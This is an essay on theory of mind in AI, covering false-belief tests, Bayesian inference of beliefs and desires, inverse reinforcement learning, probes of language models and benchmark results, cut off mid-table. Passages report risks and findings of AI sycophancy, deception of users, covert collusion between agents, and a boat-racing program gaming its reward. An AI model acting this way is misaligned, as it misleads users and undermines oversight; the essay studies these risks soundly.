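# Theory of mind in AI: would modelling human mental states make machines more ethical, explainable and trustworthy?

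## What theory of mind is and what is claimed for it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states (beliefs, wishes, intentions, feelings) to others and to use them to explain and predict their behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who has just left his house. Anyone who knows that Steve wants a banana, and that he believes there are none at home but some at the local grocery, can explain why he went out, predict where he is going and arrange to meet him there. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in 1978, in a paper about chimpanzees. The ability is also called mindreading, mentalising or folk psychology.

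Researchers in artificial intelligence have taken up theory of mind because their systems increasingly deal with people. Self-driving cars share roads with pedestrians, and chatbots give advice on work, health and love. Some researchers hold that a machine needs theory of mind to be safe, act ethically, explain itself and earn trust. Others answer that the ability is equally useful for manipulation. A machine has theory of mind here to the extent that it represents what somebody believes or wants and uses that to predict or act, so neither side has to assume that machines are conscious.

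### Sally, Anne and the marble

The standard demonstration is a short play with two dolls. Wimmer and Perner devised the method in 1983, and *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) gave it its best-known form. The experimenter introduces Sally, who has a basket, and Anne, who has a box, and checks that the child can tell them apart. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While Sally is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble.

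A child who points to the basket passes. The child knows that the marble is in the box, but Sally doesn't, and she will act on her false belief. To rule out other reasons for a wrong answer, the experimenter also asks where the marble really is, which checks that the child noticed the move, and where it was in the beginning, which checks the child's memory. Baron-Cohen and colleagues ran the scene a second time with the marble ending up in the experimenter's pocket. This gave the child three places to point at, so they could detect whether a child simply favoured or avoided one of them.

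Of 27 typically developing preschoolers, who were about four and a half on average, 23 passed both rounds. So did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children. Every child answered the control questions correctly, and the 16 autistic children who failed all pointed to where the marble really was. Drawing on numerous studies, Leslie (1994) wrote that children understand the story from about age four. Researchers dispute the old account of autism as a lack of theory of mind. LaCroix (2026), in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, argues that it is pseudoscientific to keep believing even the weaker form of this account. Baron-Cohen, Radecki and colleagues, in *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in ‘theory of mind’?*, reply that many meta-analyses show an average difference between autistic and non-autistic people.

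Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If she had watched the marble move, a child could answer correctly by reporting where the marble is, without thinking about Sally. The same is true of false-belief tests for machines, but a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, is also trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which may include the story used in the test. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) lists such contamination among the weaknesses of existing tests.

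Passing the Sally-Anne test also doesn't establish that a child or a machine would use theory of mind unprompted, because the experimenter asks about Sally. A considerate bystander would tell Sally, without being asked, that the marble has moved. This unprompted use of an inferred mental state to predict, judge or act is applied theory of mind, and a car or a personal assistant would need it.

Mental states can also nest. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, counts three "orders" in the statement "I think you believe that she knows", one for each mental state. By her count the Sally test takes two, since the child *thinks* that Sally *believes* something. Some psychologists leave out the thinker's own thought and call the same test first-order, so figures from different studies can differ by one. Most people can track up to about five orders. Higher orders matter when several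 people are involved. For example, an assistant that helps co-authors settle a disagreement has to track what each thinks the others meant.

### How people do it

There are two main accounts of how people make these attributions. According to theory-theory, they rely on a body of mostly unspoken knowledge about minds. This might include the rule that if someone wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, she will decide to take that action. If a friend wants a newspaper and believes the corner shop sells it, we can use the rule to predict that she will go there. Theory-theorists disagree about where the knowledge comes from. Some think children build it up as scientists do, by forming and revising hypotheses, and others think much of it is innate.

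Simulation theorists consider most of this knowledge unnecessary, because everyone already has a working mind. A chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move can imagine being in the opponent's position, with the opponent's aims and beliefs, decide what she would do, and expect the opponent to do the same. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can calculate it from the specifications and aerodynamic theory, or she can build a model and see what it does. On the simulation account, a person's own mind is the model. This would also explain why people tend to assume wrongly that others know what they themselves know, since they would be starting from their own state of mind and adjusting it imperfectly.

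Many philosophers and psychologists now combine the two accounts. Jane Heal, for instance, reserves simulation for cases in which one thought leads intelligibly to another. I can predict which restaurant you will phone by imagining your wish for sushi and your belief about who delivers it. But I need some theory to predict how a drug will affect your mood.

Daniel Dennett objected that imagining someone else's beliefs relies on theory, just as imagining being a suspension bridge in the wind relies on knowledge of bridges. Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that simulation can do without theory if the simulator is relevantly similar to its target, as one human being is to another. It is doubtful at best that a computer program is similar enough to a human being. A program that simulates us would need another source of knowledge about us, so its simulation would probably contain a good deal of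 theory.

### Understanding and caring

The chess player can naturally be described as empathising with her opponent, even though she wants to beat him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows this use of the word as long as it doesn't imply sympathy or benevolence. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing that feeling or being moved by it. Theory of mind, as Street points out, supports the cognitive kind. The Sally test doesn't measure affective empathy, and a child who passes could either tell Sally where her marble is or take it.

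Proponents of machine theory of mind have noticed the gap. Langley, Cîrstea and colleagues (2022), in *Theory of Mind in Humans and in Machines*, want AI systems that can infer human preferences and are also "motivated to respect" them. These are separate requirements, and research on how people read minds bears most directly on the first. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on the subject, point out that human mindreading developed among creatures who care about their reputation, fear ostracism and can get hurt. The editors are unsure whether engineers can extract the useful part without those conditions, or whether engineers should try to reproduce the conditions. They end by suggesting that human-like social intelligence may be the wrong goal for AI.

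### The case for giving it to machines

Cuzzolin, Morelli and colleagues (2020) argued for machine theory of mind in *Knowing me, knowing you*, an editorial in *Psychological Medicine* that begins with self-driving cars. Neural networks can recognise human actions on video as patterns of movement. If a child is walking steadily along the pavement towards school, a system that extends this pattern will predict more walking. If the child then sees an ice cream van across the road and darts towards it, the system will be wrong, because there was no sign of the turn in the earlier movement. People cope with such situations because they take in the scene and the kind of person in it, and can do so before anyone moves. They can guess, for example, that an elderly person standing in a hallway will probably take the lift.

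Cuzzolin and colleagues conclude from this that machines in general must have theory of mind if they are to share smoothly an environment that humans built for themselves. They claim three benefits. First, prediction will be safer, since a car that understands goals and motives can anticipate what a pattern-matcher misses. Second, work in the area will help machines make ethical decisions in critical situations. Third, once people realise that machines can reason as humans do, "there will be greater trust in AI".

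The promise of safer prediction has the most support. Cuzzolin and colleagues cite reviews of driving research which found that models that predict actions directly from observations are insufficient. They also cite an earlier experiment in which programs that inferred mental states from surface cues predicted less accurately than programs with an explicit theory of mind. They doubt that more data alone would close the gap, partly because inferring a person's wishes from behaviour requires assumptions about how that person chooses. They propose building simulations of particular kinds of people from smaller neural networks and rewarding the combinations that predict well, starting in narrow settings such as driving, where there are few possible intentions.

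The other two promises get roughly a sentence each, and no experiment supports them. The ethical promise seems to rest on the assumption that understanding people makes a machine treat them better. The ice cream van example gives some reason to doubt this. The car predicts that the child may run into the road, but it slows down because its designers gave it the aim of not hitting anyone. An ice cream seller deciding where to park could use the same prediction to sell more ice cream.

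### Trust, trustworthiness and two kinds of good explanation

The promise about trust has a different weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or thing trusted. Ideally they go together, but either can occur alone, and even trust based on good evidence can be misplaced. Cuzzolin and colleagues predict that people's attitude will change, but the machine may not deserve their trust. The resemblance behind this prediction ("it reasons like me") is weak evidence that the machine will brake in time.

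Trust is also usually trust *to do* something. One may trust a friend with the house keys and not with a secret. The person we trust has to be competent at the task in question and willing to carry it out, and theory of mind bears mainly on the competence. For a machine, whose successes and failures people can count, it makes sense to set a strict standard: justified trust means expecting the system to succeed where it does succeed and to fail where it does fail. More trust is then no improvement in itself. A user who trusted a poor system less would be better off. (Philosophers disagree about whether one can trust a machine at all or only rely on it, as one relies on an alarm clock, whose failure disappoints but does not betray.)

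Cuzzolin and colleagues write that theory of mind can supply explanations, by which they mean explanations of the person's behaviour. A system that infers that the child wants ice cream can explain why the child ran. That inference alone doesn't explain why the car braked or failed to, which is what people usually want from explainable AI.

A machine's explanation of its own conduct can succeed by convincing the listener or by being faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the decision. In the volume that Alon and colleagues edited, Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe a program called SAMI that illustrates the difference. It introduces students on an online degree course to one another and has served more than 11,000 users. In their example, a student writes that she works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul. SAMI records Seoul as her current home and matches her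 accordingly, and she objects. SAMI then corrects the entry and explains step by step that it misread the phrase about her birth when it extracted facts from her post.

Most people would probably accept this account, but it is faithful only if the error arose at that step and in that way. SAMI composes the account from a model of its own tasks and methods, so the account's accuracy depends on how well that model matches what SAMI did, including what happened inside the language model that read the post. Understanding the student's beliefs well would help SAMI choose words that satisfy her, but it would not make the account more accurate.

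### Benefits and dangers from the same ability

Street, a researcher at Google, examines six areas in which theory of mind in language models might help or harm alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave according to human values. Three of the areas concern a single user and three concern groups.

| Area | What it might improve | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Working out a user's goal | Finding the intention behind a vague request | Acting on a misreading, or serving a harmful wish |
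| Adapting the conversation | Explanations pitched at what the user already knows | Unequal answers for different users, deception, flattery |
| Empathy and anthropomorphism | More considerate replies in teaching, elderly care or psychological support | Oversharing, dependence, false expectations of the machine |
| Collective alignment | Weighing effects on many people, mediating between them | Too much influence over people's social affairs |
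| Cooperation and competition | Helpful behaviour that holds groups together | An edge in negotiation for those who have the best assistant |
| Moral judgement | Taking intentions into account, as people do | Reading intent into an act because it turned out badly |

Some of the dangers come from misreading people, and better inference would reduce that harm. A user who asks for help with a tax return may want an adviser, a completed form or a lesson in how taxes work, and a system that can tell which will serve her better. If the system also has access to her email and she complains about her boss, it may mistake her frustration for a wish to resign and send a resignation letter, when she only wanted a clearer account of a new project. Street thinks language models may be especially prone to such errors because they lack the cues people get from facial expressions and tone of voice.

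Improving a model's theory of mind may reduce the dangers of misreading people but increase those that come from reading them accurately. If a user wants to injure someone, a system that correctly infers this and helps does worse than one that misunderstands. A system that can predict how an answer will make the user feel can choose a pleasing answer over a true one, which researchers call sycophancy. A system that can infer what a person believes is also better placed to deceive them. According to Street, the risk that users will be manipulated, deceived or out-negotiated grows with the accuracy of a system's inferences and the number of orders of theory of mind it can handle.

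Evidence about people is also mixed. Children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops, but Street also cites studies in which the ringleaders among school bullies had better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims. Artificial agents in simulated negotiations scored better when they reasoned at higher orders, up to the fifth order.

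Nguyen, writing a year after Street, puts more weight on the dangers. Users face loss of privacy, more targeted deception and designs that invite unwarranted trust, while AI agents might exploit each other, escalate conflicts or secretly collude. The case is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experiments Nguyen cites show language models deceiving users under pressure or guessing an author's age and education from a text, but not how much of this depends on modelling what another party believes. Much of Street's survey is also conjecture, as she acknowledges, and she calls for research that includes a basic check on whether models adapt their answers to a user's perceived state of mind at all.

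### Four questions

The idea that theory of mind would make machines more ethical, explainable and trustworthy therefore combines several claims, some of which can be true without the others. It is easier to assess as four questions: whether the machine can infer mental states, whether it uses what it infers, what it uses it for, and whether anyone can check this.

False-belief tests are meant to measure whether a machine can infer mental states, which include wishes and feelings as well as beliefs. The assistant that sends the unwanted resignation letter fails to infer what its user wants.

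A machine might pass a theory of mind test and still not use what it infers about people. A car could represent that a child wants ice cream and drive on without slowing down. An assistant might correctly state a user's mistaken belief when asked about it, but otherwise let her act on it.

A machine that uses what it infers about a user may serve her long-term interests, her mood in the next five minutes, the company that built the system, or a stranger who has paid for access to her. A high score on the first two questions doesn't show which of these it serves, since a skilled flatterer would also score well.

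Checking is difficult because much of the process is hidden. A user is unlikely to notice which facts an answer left out for her benefit or someone else's. Street raises a harder case, in which a system mediates between several people based on feelings that it attributed to them but that none of them stated. The settlement would be hard to judge afterwards, because there would be no record of what it was supposed to satisfy. If machines come to reason at more orders of theory of mind than the five or so that people can manage, users may be unable to follow the reasoning even with a full transcript.

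## How a machine infers beliefs and wishes

Nobody can observe a belief or a wish directly, so a machine has to infer them from what a person does, says and can see. Researchers have built machines to do this in two ways. Some write down a theory of how beliefs and wishes lead to actions, and have the machine reason backwards from the action. Others train a neural network on many examples without specifying how it should make the inference. The written theories are easier to inspect. They also make it easier to see the main difficulty, which is that very different wishes can lead to the same behaviour.

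### Reasoning backwards from an action

The best-known written theory is Bayesian theory of mind. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) illustrate it in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* with a hungry student who leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck parked nearby. A building hides a second parking spot from his view. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building, even though no Mexican truck appears.

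They can conclude this because they assume that the student acts sensibly. He wouldn't walk past a truck unless he thought there might be a better one further on, and he wouldn't turn back unless he was disappointed. Baker and colleagues make the assumption precise. The student sees whatever is in his line of sight, revises his beliefs reasonably in the light of it, and chooses actions that he expects to get him what he wants without too much walking. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, then runs all this backwards. For a single action the formula is:

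Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

A is the action, D the student's desires, P what he perceives and S the situation. B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after he looks, and B stands for the two together. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The left-hand side is the probability of a particular combination of mental states and situation, given what he did. The factors on the right-hand side, from last to first, are how plausible the combination was at the start, how likely he was to see what he saw, how likely that was to change his beliefs in this way, and how likely someone with those beliefs and desires was to act as he did. The computer multiplies these factors for every combination on its list and scales the results to add up to one.

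People don't always choose the best option, so the model allows for mistakes. It makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where utility is how much the student would value the outcome, minus the effort. If β is zero, he chooses at random, and if it is very high, he almost always chooses the best option. In the first experiment the best-fitting β was 2.5, which means he is about twelve times as likely to choose one option over another if its expected utility is one unit higher.

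Sixteen people watched 73 animated scenarios of this kind and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed was behind the building. The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A simplified version, which assumed the student always knew where the trucks were, scored 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. Another model, which used only cues from his movement, such as "he walked towards it, so he wants it", matched the full model on beliefs but scored 0.62 on desires. In a second experiment, 176 people had to work out from someone's route where three hidden food carts stood. The correlation with their answers was 0.91 for the full model and 0.61 for the model based on movement cues.

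These results are good evidence for a theory of how people read minds. They are weaker evidence that the readings are correct, because the "student" was a triangle on a screen and Baker and colleagues compared the model only with observers' judgements about him. The researchers also set aside five scenarios in which no rational agent would have taken the path shown. They suggest that people probably do plan efficiently when walking to get food, and that observers may assume the same rationality in areas where people have less of it.

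### The ice cream van in numbers

The same reasoning can be applied to the child and the ice cream van from the argument of Cuzzolin and colleagues. All the probabilities here are invented. A child is walking along the pavement and there is a van across the road. Before she does anything else, the car gives a probability of 0.3 that she wants ice cream. Then she glances at the van. Suppose that a child who wants ice cream would glance with probability 0.8, and a child who doesn't would glance with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule gives:

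Pr(wants ice cream | glance) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Suppose also that she runs across the road with probability 0.25 if she wants ice cream and 0.01 if she doesn't. Before the glance, the probability that she would run across was 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 8%. After the glance, it is 0.63 × 0.25 + 0.37 × 0.01, or about 16%, even though she is still walking in a straight line.

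The glance is evidence that the child wants ice cream because children who want it are four times as likely to look at the van as those who don't. If vans were so colourful that 60% of the children who didn't want ice cream looked too, the probability that she wants it would rise only to 0.36, and the risk to about 10%. The formula ensures that the car combines its assumptions consistently, but the assumptions themselves may be wrong.

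Now suppose that a parked lorry hides the van from the child but not from the car. She may want ice cream just as much, but she won't run across the road to reach a van she doesn't know about, so the chance that she runs is about 1% whether she wants ice cream or not. If she looks in that direction, she can't be looking at the van, so her look isn't evidence either way and the probability that she wants ice cream stays at 0.3.

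A car that assumed she had all of its information would wrongly put the risk at 8%, or 16% if she happened to look that way. A child makes the same error by saying that Sally will look in the box. Here the error would only make the car brake unnecessarily. But the lorry may drive off, and once the girl can see the van, the risk is 8% again. A car that represents her wish and her belief separately can predict this rise and slow down before the lorry moves.

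A machine can also use a person's behaviour to infer facts about the world. If the lorry blocks the car's view but not the child's, her sudden interest in the space behind it is evidence that something is there. Participants in the food cart experiment reasoned this way when they located carts they couldn't see.

Inferring beliefs and desires is harder on a real street than in these experiments. Exact planning under uncertainty is computationally intractable in general, and although good approximations exist for small grids like those in the experiments, a street has many more people and possible actions. The model also holds desires fixed during an episode and considers one person at a time. Baker and colleagues say it is an open question whether the model can be extended to nested states, such as a man's belief about what his wife wants him to think.

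### Learning what people want

Predicting what the child will do requires only a rough idea of her wishes, but a machine that is supposed to act on someone's behalf needs a much better one. Methods for inferring wishes from behaviour are usually called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers give a program a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the program learns to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Bayesian theory of mind also infers desires from behaviour, along with beliefs and perceptions.

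The method is attractive because people are bad at writing down what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a program that was supposed to win a boat race in the game CoastRunners. Its designers rewarded it for points, and it learned to score highly by going round in circles without finishing the course. A program that could infer the aim by watching people race would not need a hand-written reward. It would also have an advantage over a program that only copied people, because it could pursue the aim better than they do and in situations nobody has demonstrated.

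The inference depends on an assumption about how people choose. Most methods assume that people always choose the best option, or that they usually do and otherwise err at random, as in Baker and colleagues' formula. But many human errors are systematic. Someone who watches videos until two every night and regrets it every morning is repeating the same mistake. A program that treats such mistakes as random will infer that she prefers videos to sleep, and every further night will strengthen that inference. Some researchers build particular biases into their programs, such as the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and infer the bias and the preference together. This works if the designers know which biases to look for.

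### One behaviour, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a machine could do without such assumptions if it had enough data. They suppose it knows what a person would do in every situation (her policy, π), which no real machine could know. They then split the explanation of her behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into what she does and includes all her rationality and biases. The explanation fits if p(R) = π.

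The machine has to infer two unknowns, the reward function and the planner, from the same observed behaviour. For any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour. Suppose the child runs across the road without looking and buys an ice cream. The table gives one explanation that most people would accept and three others that fit equally well.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
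|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | Ice cream, and to arrive unhurt | Sensibly, but she forgets to look when excited | Stopping the traffic |
| Perfectly rational | Exactly what she did, including not looking | Always the best action | Leaving her alone |
| Perfectly anti-rational | The opposite of what she did | Always the worst action | Making her do something else |
| Indifferent | Nothing | She would act this way whatever she wanted | Nothing |

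Armstrong and Mindermann's surprising result is that Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations, doesn't rule out the last three, even though they seem silly. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The perfectly rational explanation needs a description of her behaviour and a short instruction that she wants whatever she does. The other two odd explanations are about as short. The forgetful explanation has to specify her biases in detail, and human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to get such differences right.

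The razor also fails to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. If we take any sensible explanation, reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner minimise instead of maximise, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is hardly any longer. A machine that picks the wrong explanation could do great harm. Whatever it does, its performance will be at least half as bad as the worst possible under some reward function consistent with its observations.

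Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable choice of programming language. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex, based on arguments from psychology and on the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple recipe for that explanation.

People infer beliefs and wishes from behaviour all the time. When a child runs into the road, most of us agree that she forgot to look. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" are ideas about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A designer could build in some of them, such as that children don't want cars to hit them, and leave the rest to the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair"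 and point to a program that starts by assuming people choose fairly well and then adjusts for their systematic errors.

Asking the child what she wants would not settle the matter by itself, because her answer is more behaviour, and a perfectly anti-rational child would say the opposite of what she wanted. Her answer helps only if we make the reasonable assumption that people are usually sincere. The theorem covers only behaviour, so it does not apply to evidence about how her brain reaches decisions. Such evidence might distinguish a child who plans from one who follows a fixed routine, but someone would still have to decide which brain processes count as wanting.

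I think both sides of this exchange are right about different things.

The theorem shows that more observation can't replace the assumptions, and that successful prediction can't show that they are correct, since every row of the table predicts the same behaviour. The reply shows that plausible assumptions are available and that a machine which has them can learn a good deal, but not that people would agree on the details. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people also disagree about which choices are rational in some well-known gambling problems.

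The theorem therefore matters less for the car than for a personal assistant. The car has to predict whether the child will run, and all four explanations lead to the same prediction. But whether an assistant should block the videos at midnight depends on which explanation is true.

### Learning from examples

Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced a neural network called ToMnet in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). It learns to predict agents by observing their behaviour, without a hand-written theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions. It uses meta-learning, which means it trains on many agents so that it can better predict new ones. *Human-Oriented World Model* (2026) notes that the experiments used artificial agents in simple gridworlds, which are small worlds made of squares.

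This way of learning needs a lot of data. A program can generate as many artificial agents as the network needs and record everything each one does. There is no comparable supply of data on children near ice cream vans, and the cases that matter most, in which a child suddenly runs, are rare. A written theory can work with less data because it already includes the connection between wanting, believing and running.

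Language models avoid part of this problem because human writing is full of people who act on what they believe. Developers train these models mainly to predict text, and theory of mind might help with that. It is hard to tell whether a model tracks a character's beliefs or only reproduces familiar phrases, so some researchers have looked inside the models to find out.

### Beliefs inside language models

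In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave a small model, Mistral-7B, a set of stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague replaces the milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. A statement followed each story, for instance that the pitcher contains oat milk. If Noor missed the swap, the statement is false but she believes it.

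The researchers recorded the activity of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They then trained linear probes on the recordings. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in a network's activity to give a yes or no. Probes could detect whether the statement was true from the activity of many heads. Probes for whether Noor believed the statement did no better than guessing on most heads, but were right more than 80% of the time on a group of heads in the middle layers.

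A probe can find information that the model never uses. Zhu and colleagues therefore changed the heads' activity to see whether the answers changed, a technique called steering. They shifted the activity in the direction that the probes associated with "she believes it, but it is false". The model's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while a shift in a random direction made no difference. Accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%, so part of the improvement may come from a general tendency to answer that the character is mistaken. That tendency can't explain all of it, because the share of stories for which the model got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%. When the model had to infer beliefs from actions, accuracy rose less on false beliefs, from 22% to 44%, and fell more on true ones, from 91% to 61%.

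Later work has extended these findings and complicated them. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, found that probes read others' beliefs more accurately from larger models and, above all, from models with additional training after the first stage. The representations were also sensitive to the wording of the prompt, even when the change should have helped. A probe might succeed by picking up something that merely accompanies belief in the test stories, and in a further study, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, the group added control tasks to rule out such confounds. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes can also read a character's beliefs from a model that watches video. (Probes can read a model's guesses about its own user too, which raises questions of privacy.)

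The models may represent something more general than belief. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared three kinds of problem. The first was the usual story about a character who misses a change. The second was about a photograph taken before the change, which shows how things used to be. The third was a few lines of Python code that had nothing to do with minds. If a program copies a list and then changes the original, the copy keeps the old values, but if it only gives the list a second name, the change shows up under both names.

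The researchers ran a model, Qwen2.5-14B, on pairs of such problems, copied the output of one attention head from one run into the other, and measured how far the answer shifted. They repeated this for all 1,920 heads to map which ones affected the answer. One group in the middle layers detected whether a belief, photograph or copy no longer matched the current state of the world. A largely separate group in later layers used this signal to look up either the old location or the new one. The map for beliefs was very similar to the one for Python code (a correlation of 0.90) and less similar to the one for photographs (0.76).

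The steering results were consistent with this. A direction derived from photograph problems shifted the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than one derived from belief problems did. The belief direction transferred less well to code, where it had only 36% of the effect of the code direction. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs.

On this evidence, the model treats Sally's belief much like an outdated copy of a file. That is enough to pass the Sally-Anne test and, by the functional definition, to count as some degree of theory of mind. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) is consistent with this, finding that once a model has a reliable record of what happened in a story, its remaining difficulty with beliefs is much smaller than earlier results had suggested. But an outdated copy, such as an old photograph,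 has no wishes to infer. Tracking such copies would not have been enough for observers of the hungry student, who had to work out what he believed and what he wanted together, from a single walk.

### Do explicit mental states still help?

Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, argue that a separate representation of beliefs and wishes is worth building even if language models learn some of this by themselves. A world model is a system that represents its surroundings and predicts how they will change. Most represent only physical things, but Fei and Zhao want them to include what each person knows, wants, feels and considers acceptable.

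The MENTIS system takes a language model through a fixed series of steps, with no new training. The model describes the scene, including everyone's mental states, and works out what the person in question can see and know. For each of six possible actions, it predicts what would happen physically and what the people involved would then think. It scores these outcomes for physical plausibility, consistency with the person's beliefs and aims, and social appropriateness. A fixed rule then chooses an action based on the scores.

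Fei and Zhao tested eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 448 short scenes, most of them text and the rest images or video. For each scene, the models had to choose the person's most likely next action. The scores are averages over the eight models, on a measure close to the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sees the six options but not the scene | 31.3 |
| Answers directly | 63.3 |
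| Reasons in words first | 74.6 |
| Reasons six times and takes the majority answer | 77.9 |
| Writes free notes on the situation first | 80.3 |
| Fills in a structured list of physical and mental states | 82.6 |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9 |
| MENTIS without mental states | 75.8 |
| MENTIS without physical states | 71.4 |
| People | 98.5 |

The most informative result is the score of 75.8 for MENTIS without mental states. Even with all its other steps in place, the system did no better than a model that reasons several times and takes a vote. For the strongest model, the gain over answering directly was also largest in scenes about relations between people (26 points) and smallest in scenes about objects (14 points), as we would expect if mental states were responsible for the gain.

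There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Six rounds of reasoning probably don't match the computation MENTIS uses, since it predicts a physical and a mental outcome for each of six actions and does several other things. The test may also favour MENTIS, because Fei and Zhao wrote the wrong options to differ in physical feasibility, fit with beliefs and intentions, and social consequences, which are nearly the same things that MENTIS scores.

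More importantly, the characters in the scenes are fictional, and the correct answer is what the dataset's makers judged to be the "uniquely defensible best action". Real people often do something else. The human score of 98.5 means that people agree with the makers about what a character would sensibly do, and MENTIS scores almost as high. Fei and Zhao conclude that explicit mental modelling is "essential for predicting human decisions", but their test, like the food truck experiments, measures agreement with human judgement about invented people. They did not compare any prediction with a decision that someone had actually made.

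The experiment compares a language model that answers straight away with the same model made to write down who knows and wants what. Because a language model fills in the mental states, this is also not quite a contest between explicit mental states and pattern learning. The benefit shrinks as models improve. Compared with six rounds of reasoning, MENTIS added 11.7 points to the score of GPT-4.1 and 7.1 to that of the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. It may shrink further, though seven points is still a considerable gain for one of the best models in the test.

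In some situations, modelling mental states adds nothing. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, describes an American military research programme that built AI coaches with abilities like theory of mind for search and rescue teams. The abilities were largely redundant because the teams could do well on the experimental tasks without much social interaction. Gurney also cites simulations of negotiation in which higher-order theory of mind helped in unpredictable settings but did harm in simple ones, where it used up resources and could stop at the wrong level. Fei and Zhao themselves say that a simpler model may be enough unless people lack relevant information, their mental states change what it makes sense to do, and actions carry a social meaning.

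This suggests that the car can predict the child's movements along most of the pavement by extending her current path, and that inferring her beliefs and wishes is worth the computation when there is something across the road that she might want and may or may not have seen.

People can also read explicit states, so when MENTIS chooses wrongly, researchers can check whether it misjudged what a character knew or what an action would lead to. Fei and Zhao did this by replacing the system's descriptions with correct ones, one stage at a time. With GPT-5.6 Sol, correcting the predicted outcomes of each action raised the score from 90.7 to 94.2, more than correcting any other single stage. A system can also reach the right answer from a wrong description, and someone who checked only the answers would not notice that it had misunderstood the person. Fei and Zhao define a separate measure for such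 cases, called "right answer, wrong world".

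## How well current models read minds, and whether they use what they read

Most of the evidence about theory of mind in language models comes from asking them questions about short stories. Recent models answer the classic questions almost perfectly. They do much worse at applied theory of mind, such as answering questions that depend on what a character believes but don't mention belief.

### The dispute over the first passes

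In 2023 Michal Kosinski tested language models on stories modelled on the Sally-Anne test. GPT-4 did so well that he argued theory of mind had emerged spontaneously. Tomer Ullman replied the same year with small changes to the stories that made an older model, GPT-3, fail. In one, the container was transparent, so the character could see what was inside and had no reason to hold a false belief. *ToMBench* (2024), a broad collection of theory of mind tests, calls this the "Clever Hans" problem, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people nearby. A model might likewise pick up on phrases that usually accompany a false belief.

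Later studies used a wider range of tasks and compared models with people. Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and human participants tasks that included hints, irony and faux pas, and their study was one of several from this period to report human-level ability. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested the most deeply nested mental states. They wrote seven new stories, which could not have been in any model's training data. Each story came with ten true-or-false statements about what the characters thought or felt about one another, from the second order (the level of the Sally-Anne test, by their count) to the sixth, and ten about plain facts to check comprehension. The researchers collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK, each of whom judged one statement.

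| Order | GPT-4 (% correct) | Flan-PaLM (% correct) | People (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
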